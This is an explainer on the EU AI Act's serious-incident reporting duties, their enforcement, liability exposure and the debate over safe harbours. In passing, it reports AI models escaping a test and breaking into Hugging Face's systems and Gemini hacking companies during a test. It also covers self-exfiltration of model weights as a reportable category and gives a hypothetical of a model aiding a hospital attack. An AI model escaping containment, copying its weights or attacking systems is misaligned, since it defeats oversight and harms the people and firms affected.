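# Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act and the use of reports in enforcement and liability

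## What must be reported, by whom and how fast

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply on different dates. Two of its articles require companies to report serious incidents, meaning cases in which AI has led to certain grave harms. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report to national regulators. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. In both articles, a provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

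The authority learns from incident reports about dangers that companies usually see first. A report may also be evidence against the company that wrote it, because the authority can punish the company and people harmed by the AI may want to use the report in a lawsuit. People disagree about whether the law should shield reports from these uses.

### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions, or is the source of some other incident, and this brings about at least one of four outcomes, "directly or indirectly":

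- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) someone breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The full wording is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025), which explains how to apply the duty.

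A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, falls outside this list. A blackout that engineers repair the same evening does not meet point (b), which requires the disruption to be irreversible, but point (a) applies if someone dies during the blackout. Point (c), unlike the others, lacks the word "serious", so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection of one job applicant would be a serious incident.

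The definition also covers only AI systems, which are working products such as a program that ranks job applications. A model is the trained component inside a system, and one model can be part of thousands of products from other companies. Article 55 nevertheless uses the term "serious incident" for models, and the Act does not define the term separately for them.

### Article 73, step by step

An AI system is high-risk if the Act lists its use in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and running power grids, or if it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I). The provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on the market) in the Member State where the incident occurred. *Article 73*, a web copy of the provision from the nonprofit Future of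 Life Institute, gives the reporting steps in full.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, added an exception (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If one company built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model beneath it, its report goes to the AI Office. An example would be a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model. Reports about AI built into a very large online platform or search engine also go to the AI Office. National authorities still handle some systems built on a company's own model, including systems for critical infrastructure and systems inside regulated products.

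The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital. It is unclear whose knowledge counts. "Where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer has to report in the provider's place, or it may mean that the 15 days can start when a hospital learns of an incident, even if the provider has not yet heard of it. In its draft guidance, the European Commission mostly counts from the provider's awareness, but in one passage it writes "provider/deployer".

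An event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so a provider can hardly be aware of one before it at least suspects its own system. A provider that investigates slowly could therefore argue that its 15 days have not begun. The wording leaves room for that argument, but it would be weak if the provider had the relevant logs on its servers all along.

More serious events have shorter limits. If a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death, and within 10 days at the latest. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement". The latter is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or where the company is based, or the same unlawful practice by one operator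 in at least three Member States at once. The Commission reads Article 73 as covering a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident.

Two days is very little time to work out why a complex system failed. For that reason the provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. (In the draft guidance this "may" has become a "should".)

After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities, so a patch for the fault may have to wait. The Commission's examples of alterations include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. Under Article 73, the provider doesn't need permission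 for any of these, but it has to tell the authority first. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's duties under Article 73. Under the draft, a provider that does not answer a message within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

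The duty is narrower where other EU law already requires reports. Under the AI Act, providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere need to report only breaches of fundamental rights (point (c)). This also applies to AI in medical devices, whose manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under the medical device rules.

### How the Commission reads the duty

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, eight weeks late. The draft lists four aims for the reporting duty: an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, accountability for providers (and to some extent users), timely corrective measures, and transparency that builds public trust. It does not discuss whether accountability might discourage companies from providing early warning.

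The draft's reading of "directly or indirectly" is broad. A malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if a human decision came in between. If an AI system misreads a scan and a physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the patient's harm. Other examples are a credit scoring system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, so that a bank refuses them a loan, and a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity before any human sees their applications. Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour can all be the initial incident or malfunction.

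The Commission then says the causal link should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "unexpected errors" by users. It will be hard to tell which incidents this excludes. Doctors who trust a wrong risk score are presumably doing what the provider expected. A doctor who overlooks a warning on a cluttered screen has made an arguably foreseeable error, and the provider that designed the screen must also decide whether to report the incident.

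On fundamental rights, the draft goes well beyond interpreting single words. The Commission argues that because Article 73 is about serious incidents, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and do so on a large scale, should be reportable. Otherwise authorities would receive many reports that need no action. This limit is sensible administratively, but nothing in the text of point (c) supports the phrase "on a large scale". The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own example of the single refused loan, which passes the causal test but would fail the scale test.

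The thresholds for the other harms are more concrete. Serious harm to health includes temporary impairment of a body function, any condition that requires a hospital stay, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant daily activities. Damage to property is serious when it leaves the property unusable for its purpose, and should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for instance, it requires rebuilding physical installations, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or corrupts essential records beyond recovery.

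Much of the draft deals with overlaps between the AI Act and other reporting rules. Operators of essential services already report serious disruptions under the directives on the resilience of critical entities (CER) and cybersecurity (NIS2). Banks and other financial firms report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The Commission concludes that for AI in power, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. One of its examples is a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so keeps cutting off poor districts. The Commission reaches a similar conclusion for financial firms' credit scoring and insurance pricing. It promises to explain later how the AI Act's reporting rules relate to data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act.

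### A worked example: a failed grid controller

Suppose a software vendor brings a new AI control system for electricity grids onto the market in January 2028, and the system counts as a safety component. On Monday 6 March 2028 it miscalculates the load on a substation and fails to disconnect it. Two large transformers burn out, and replacements will take more than a year to arrive. The grid operator, which is the deployer, works out the same afternoon that the control system was at fault.

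If "immediately" means 24 hours, the operator has to tell the vendor by Tuesday 7 March. Suppose the vendor finds out that day. The disruption is irreversible by the Commission's criteria because it involves the loss of specialised equipment that nobody can quickly replace, so the vendor's report is due on Thursday 9 March (or on Wednesday, if the deadline runs from when the operator knew). If the vendor does not yet know whether the transformers are beyond repair, it should send an incomplete report anyway. Its engineers may install a corrected configuration in the meantime, but if the change alters the system that failed and could obscure what went wrong, the vendor has to inform the authority first.

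On Friday 10 March the vendor learns that a patient on a home ventilator died during the outage. The death has a separate reporting deadline of Monday 20 March, and the vendor must report sooner if it already suspects the connection. If the operator had restored power within hours and the worst harm had been a warehouse of spoiled frozen food, only the general deadline of Wednesday 22 March would apply.

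NIS2 also requires the operator to submit an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

The analysis so far applies Article 73 as if no other law existed. On the European Commission's view of overlaps, however, the vendor would have to report neither the transformers nor the death, because CER and NIS2 already apply to power grids. Yet elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission considers almost the same case. It says that if a vendor learns that an operator has reported a severe disruption under NIS2, and the vendor's AI caused it, the event "should also be considered a serious incident" under the AI Act, provided that it is irreversible. The two passages are consistent only if the event is a serious incident that the vendor need not report, which would make the second passage pointless.

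The text of the Act seems to favour the wider duty. The exemption in Article 73 is for *providers* who are subject to equivalent reporting rules. CER and NIS2 bind the operators of essential services, and a software vendor may not be one. If the vendor stays silent, the operator's NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which is not necessarily the body that can have a faulty product pulled from every other grid in the country. (The operator would also have to notify the market surveillance authority under Article 26(5), so the regulator would not be wholly in the dark, but the operator has no access to the vendor's source code or its other customers.)

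### The guidance is still a draft

A final version of the guidance should settle such questions. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the web page that announced the consultation, invited comments until 7 November 2025, especially on the overlaps. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final text to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and no final version appears to have come out since. The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis where examples should go, and the sentence on when a provider should contact the body that certified its product breaks off at the colon.

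The draft came with a reporting template for high-risk systems. Article 73 does not list what a report must include, so in practice the template will determine how much a company has to put in writing about its own faults while the investigation is still going on.

### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report "relevant information" about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers must act "without undue delay", but the clause sets no limit in days. It also has no rule on incomplete reports and no ban on altering the model before an investigation.

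Most of the detail comes from the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which the European Commission points to as a way to demonstrate compliance. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents, and the deadlines for the initial report largely copy those in Article 73.

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
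|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of the model's weights | no separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

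The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). The Code requires a company to report to the AI Office within five days if its model copies its own weights to an outside server or someone steals them, even if no one has been killed and nothing has been damaged yet. The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which is a clearer starting point than the one in Article 73.

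Until an incident is resolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Together, the reports cover the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The most delicate item is a root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The company also reports related patterns from its monitoring, including data on near misses, which never trigger a report by themselves.

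In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports on these models. It said at the same time that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that has not signed the Code is still bound by Article 55, but it has to decide for itself what "without undue delay" means and, if necessary, defend that interpretation before the AI Office.

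### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because it is in Chapter IX and the amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reprints the legislature's reasons, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and these reasons concern only the postponed sections.

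So Article 73 formally applies today, but it doesn't yet cover any systems, because Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides for national delegations, that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act may apply on paper but "do not yet have practical effect". Its example was the article on the right to an explanation, but the same reasoning applies to Article 73, and the final law kept the relevant structure. The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) is itself postponed because it is in Section 3.

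Even after December 2027, the duty will apply only gradually. High-risk systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the recitals, a system counts as already on the market if at least one unit of the same type and model was on the market before the date. Had the vendor in the example sold its first grid controller in November 2027, it could have gone on selling identical ones for years without a duty to report under Article 73.

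Article 73 no longer applies to AI in machinery. The draft guidance still gives machinery as an example of a product whose makers must report, but the Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that sectoral law governs. By August 2028, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 73.

Article 55 is the reporting duty with practical force at present. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have a grace period, until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's (2025) list of frequently asked questions. This mostly helps older models, because companies replace their leading ones quickly. OpenAI has already informed the AI Office of an incident in July 2026, in which its models escaped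 from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

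## What authorities, courts and the public can do with a report

The AI Act does not stop an authority from using an incident report against the company that filed it, and it does not bar the use of reports in court. It also grants no immunity for what a company discloses in a report. The Act does limit who may read a report, and an authority may count a company's openness in its favour when setting a fine.

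### High-risk systems: what the regulator does next

Suppose the grid vendor from the earlier example reports the destroyed transformers on Thursday 9 March 2028. Article 73(8) then gives the market surveillance authority until 16 March to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products. Article 19 requires the authority to take a product that presents a serious risk off the market if nothing else removes the risk, and to base that decision on a risk assessment.

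A withdrawal within the week will probably be rare, because Article 18 of the same regulation gives a company at least 10 working days to comment before an authority decides against it, except in urgent cases. More often, the authority will presumably spend the first week opening an investigation and asking questions. In its draft guidance, the European Commission expects providers to answer within 24 hours.

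The authority must immediately notify the Commission of the incident, whether or not the authority has taken any action itself. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies can request documents on Annex III systems from the authority if they need them for their work, under Article 77 as reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They enforce other laws with other penalties, so a report about a hiring tool that mishandles applicants' personal data could lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

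Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets the authority use any document or statement as evidence in its investigations, with no exception for documents that the law required a company to write. Article 74 of the AI Act also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and other tests have not been enough to decide this.

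If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check under Article 79 whether the system complies with the Act. A serious incident report will often provide that reason. If the system fails the check, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The provider must fix every affected system it has sold in the EU, so the grid vendor would have to fix any affected systems beyond the one substation. If the provider does too little, the authority can ban the system from the national market.

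Under Article 82, the authority can order changes even to a high-risk system that meets every requirement, if the system still presents a risk. A vendor that broke no rule could therefore lose sales because it reported an incident. Still, such an order protects the vendor's other customers and does not punish the vendor, and reports would be of little use to an authority that could not act on them.

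### Fines for providers of high-risk systems

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, is not on the list as amended in July 2026 and reprinted in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*. An authority that wants to fine a provider for failing to report therefore has to do so indirectly.

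One route is Article 16, which is on the list and requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. Article 17 in turn requires procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures clearly breaches Article 16, but one that has good procedures and misses a single deadline has a decent defence.

Article 16 also refers to Article 20, which requires providers to inform the authorities immediately when they learn that their system presents a risk. Many serious incidents will reveal such a risk, so a provider that fails to report one will often breach Article 20 as well. If neither route applies, national law determines the penalty. Article 99(1) requires each Member State to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the amounts may differ between countries.

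Deployers are in a worse position on paper. Article 99(4) lists their duty under Article 26 to pass on news of an incident, so a hospital that fails to do so can be fined directly, up to the 3% ceiling. Providers whose systems the AI Office supervises can also be fined directly, because the new Article 75c lets the AI Office impose these fines for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If OpenAI failed to report an incident with a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could fine it for that alone. A rival that built the same tool on someone else's model would answer to a national authority, which would have to use one of the indirect routes, and it is hard to think of a good reason for the difference.

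The fines above are for not reporting. The fault that caused the incident may be a separate breach with its own fine, and a full report can help to prove that breach.

The maximum fine for supplying misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The provision covers only information that a company supplies "in reply to a request". A provider that leaves something out of its first report can therefore be fined under this provision only if it repeats the omission when the authority asks a follow-up question.

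When an authority sets a fine, Article 99(7) requires it to consider how it found out about the infringement, "in particular whether, and if so to what extent, the operator notified the infringement". It must also consider the operator's cooperation and efforts to reduce the harm. The notification factor is the closest the Act comes to rewarding a report, but it may help the operator little. Reporting an incident under Article 73 is not necessarily the same as notifying an infringement. The Act also sets no fixed discount, whereas under EU cartel law the first company to confess can escape its fine entirely.

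The GDPR contains almost the same factor for setting fines. In their 2017 guidelines on fines, the European data protection authorities advised that a company does not earn a reduction merely by fulfilling its duty to notify a data breach. If AI regulators follow that reading, a provider would not earn a reduction merely by filing its compulsory report on time. It would have to do more, for instance by pointing out that it had broken the law.

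### General-purpose models

The AI Office can respond to an Article 55 report by requesting information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can request measures ranging from compliance with particular duties to withdrawing the model from the market. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

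Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, and it can do so directly for a breach of the reporting duty in Article 55. The maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

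Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine for Google's parent company Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Christoph says the ceiling is lower, at 1%, for ignoring an information request, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every breach. The bigger doubt is whether the AI Office has enough staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

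When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The article does not mention self-notification, but a signatory that reports as the Code of Practice requires can argue that this should lower its fine. A company outside the Code can make only a general appeal to proportionality.

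The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. It has no special rule for incident reports. The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it may also keep a model off the market at that stage if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. To evaluate a model, it can ask for the weights and as much access as the provider's employees have.

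Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can then see the case file, subject to limits that protect secrets. These limits do not prevent the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement".

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If the conduct is continuing, the period starts only when it stops. Failing to file a required report is arguably continuing conduct, so the five years might not start while the report remains unfiled.

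General EU law may limit what a company can be forced to report. In *Orkem*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over incriminating facts and documents but cannot force it to admit an infringement. Under that rule, authorities would be able to demand most of an incident report, such as the dates, the model's outputs and the logs. A root cause analysis that explains which of the company's safeguards failed, and why, is closer to an admission. No court appears to have ruled on this for the AI Act.

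### Who else can read a report

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and national security. Article 55(3) extends this duty to reports on general-purpose models. Authorities must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

The rule mainly keeps information from competitors and the public. It leaves considerable room for other authorities:

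- National authorities send an annual report to the Commission and to competition authorities, with anything from their work that may matter for competition law.
- Banking supervisors should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.
- The Commission and Member States may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.
- Article 78 does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law, so it is no shield against a prosecutor.

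The Omnibus added a rule that when the AI Office investigates an AI system under the new Article 75a, it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include fining the company. This limit covers only information collected "pursuant to this Article", but incident reports arrive under Article 75(1a). The articles on general-purpose models contain no similar limit.

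Journalists and researchers can try to obtain reports through access-to-documents law. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, court proceedings or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only parts of a document are sensitive, the Commission has to release the rest.

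It is unclear how public access to AI incident reports will work. In cartel and state aid cases, the EU courts have let the Commission presume that its whole file is confidential, without checking each document. The Commission would probably ask for the same treatment for incident reports, at least during an investigation. But in *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a drug company's clinical study report with some redactions. The public may therefore be able to get a redacted incident report some time after the case has closed. Access to reports made to national authorities depends on each country's freedom of information law.

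The public will learn more from published decisions than from reports. If the AI Office finds that a system under its supervision breaks the Act, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. Article 101 does not require this for fines on model providers. People who suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority or use the online complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither route gives them a right to see a report.

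### Lawsuits by people harmed

A person who sues can seek the report from the company instead of the authority, because the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets a court order the company to hand over evidence. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent.

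In the grid example, the family of the patient who died during the outage could sue the vendor. If they presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court would order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and could take steps to protect trade secrets. The family would likely ask for the incident report and the logs and internal analyses behind it. The directive makes no exception for reports that a company had to file.

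If the vendor refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the family shows that the system violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the death. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely for the court to presume it. The vendor can rebut each presumption. The court also considers a recall made after the report when it assesses whether the product was defective, but a recall alone doesn't create a presumption.

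The Product Liability Directive does not give incident reports the protection that EU competition law gives to cartel confessions. Under the 2014 directive on damages claims in competition cases, courts can never order the disclosure of statements in which companies confess to a cartel in return for leniency. Without that rule, customers could use a company's confession as evidence in lawsuits against it.

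However, many serious incidents fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The grid operator cannot use it to recover the cost of its transformers. A job applicant whom a hiring tool rejected because of her gender cannot claim either, because discrimination alone is not damage under the directive. Both must rely on contracts or national law, and national courts differ in how readily they order a defendant to produce documents.

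The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims. In some cases, it would also have required them to presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament have since renewed calls for liability rules.

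### What "not an admission of wrongdoing" is worth

Recital (j) of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is meant to reassure companies. In it, signatories recognise that "the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal notes that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

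Even if the recital on admissions of wrongdoing holds, it protects companies less than it may seem to. An admission of wrongdoing concedes a legal conclusion, for example that the company broke the Act, whereas a report mostly contains facts. Suppose a company reports that its model helped a user attack a hospital, and that staff had switched off a safety filter the week before. The company has not admitted that it broke the law, and it can argue in court that it did not. But the AI Office, or a claimant who obtains the report, can use the fact about the filter to show negligence. To prevent that, the law would need a rule against using the report as evidence. The recital is not such a rule, and it appears in a voluntary code that does not bind courts.

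Under the same recital, companies should record relevant information before any incident happens, because it may otherwise be lost. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years. Both practices make investigations easier and leave more evidence if someone sues.

The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity has a similar clause, but in binding law. Under Article 23(1), the "mere act of notification" must not expose the notifying organisation to increased liability. In the grid example, the clause protects the operator when it notifies the cybersecurity authority, but the vendor has no such clause for its report under the AI Act. The protection covers only the act of notifying, not the content of the notification. If the notification shows that the operator had ignored a security warning for months, the clause does not prevent a fine for that.

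Germany goes further for data breaches. Under section 43(4) of its Federal Data Protection Act, the authorities may use a company's breach notification in proceedings to fine that company only if the company consents. They can still fine the company based on other evidence.

Of these laws, Regulation 376/2014 on aviation gives the broadest protection. It requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety occurrences, and it prohibits Member States, the EU's aviation safety agency and aviation organisations from using the information to attribute blame or liability. Member States also may not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements that they know of only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. The regulation mainly protects people who report or are mentioned in a report, and it protects employees from employer retaliation. It does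 not protect wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

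## Whether reports should be shielded from enforcement

EU law protects pilots who report their mistakes but does not give AI companies the same protection. Researchers, campaigners and the companies disagree about whether it should. Some instead want reports to lead to penalties more often and want the public to see more of the reports. The industry's association would keep reports compulsory for serious harm and use a confidential channel for lesser events.

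### The case for protecting companies that report

In the earlier example, a company's staff switched off a safety filter a week before its model helped a user attack a hospital. The engineers may want to explain everything, but the lawyers will point out that the AI Office can seek a fine and that the hospital may sue. The company has to report, but it still decides when it is sure enough of the model's role for the reporting deadline to start running, how much of the root cause analysis to write down, and how hard to look for further causes. If anything it admits could lead to a fine or damages, the report will tend to be late, thin and legalistic. The AI Office will struggle to notice what is missing, because the evidence is on the company's servers.

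Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for shielding reports from enforcement in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They want developers to report near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. IAPS, the think tank of one co-author, says in its summary of the same title that regulation could include "safe harbor provisions that protect companies from legal liability arising from participation" in the scheme. The law would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a safe harbour, but the others came from universities and research institutes.

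The most recent proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026. It has seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
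4. Require more reliable "agent attribution", so that investigators can trace what an AI agent did back to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Six of GovAI's seven proposals would add to companies' duties, so GovAI is not asking for leniency overall. The seventh, the safe harbour, supports the other six. A duty to report near misses, for example, works only if companies look for them, and a regulator can't easily check how hard a company has looked.

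The effect of a safe harbour depends on what it covers. In the hospital example, the narrowest version would stop the AI Office from punishing the company merely for reporting, as NIS2 does in cybersecurity. A wider one, like Germany's rule on data breaches, would keep the report out of proceedings over fines, but investigators could still find the switched-off filter in the company's logs. The widest would rule out a fine for the filter. Because the authority would lose little evidence under the German version, that version fits well with GovAI's independent investigations but may not reassure the company much. To change what companies write, a safe harbour probably has to prevent some fines that the authority could otherwise impose.

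A shield for reports would also have to deal with lawsuits. The Commission could probably try out lower fines by announcing a policy, as it did for cartels in 1996. But it can't waive a hospital's right to sue, so protection from private claims would need legislation.

One objection to a safe harbour is that it lets careless companies avoid penalties by reporting their own faults. Supporters can answer that the law could exclude some cases. Aviation law does not protect wilful misconduct, and a rule for AI could also exclude repeated faults and reports that omit important facts. But each exclusion makes companies less certain that they are protected. A company that isn't sure whether switching off a filter counts as gross negligence will write its report as if there were no safe harbour.

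American officials have treated the victims of AI attacks differently from the companies that build AI. The White House's AI task force wants federal agencies to give companies affected by AI-driven attacks at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the large AI companies in September that the government would not be their "liability shield". The task force's policy might have helped Hugging Face in the July 2026 case, but it would not obviously have helped OpenAI.

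### The case for penalties and publicity

In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories want the Commission to enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice in full, and to follow up its requests for information with "the full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the risk changed in 2026 because new models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems.

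The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, for example about their use of computing power and the results of their evaluations. The signatories want this because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. An incident report is also a company's own declaration, and if nobody can check it, the company risks little by leaving the safety filter out of it.

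Recent delays support the view that companies are slow to disclose incidents when disclosure is voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. This is better evidence for a clear duty to report than for heavy fines, because it doesn't show what companies do when a clear duty exists but the regulator rarely enforces it.

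Supporters of protection reply that enforcement falls hardest on honest companies, because the regulator knows most about them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, partly agree. They expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary. They propose making more reports compulsory so that companies no longer gain by staying silent. To keep the burden low, companies would send a short notice at first and the details after dealing with the incident. Companies could also anonymise and combine some reports, which would inform governments "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues".

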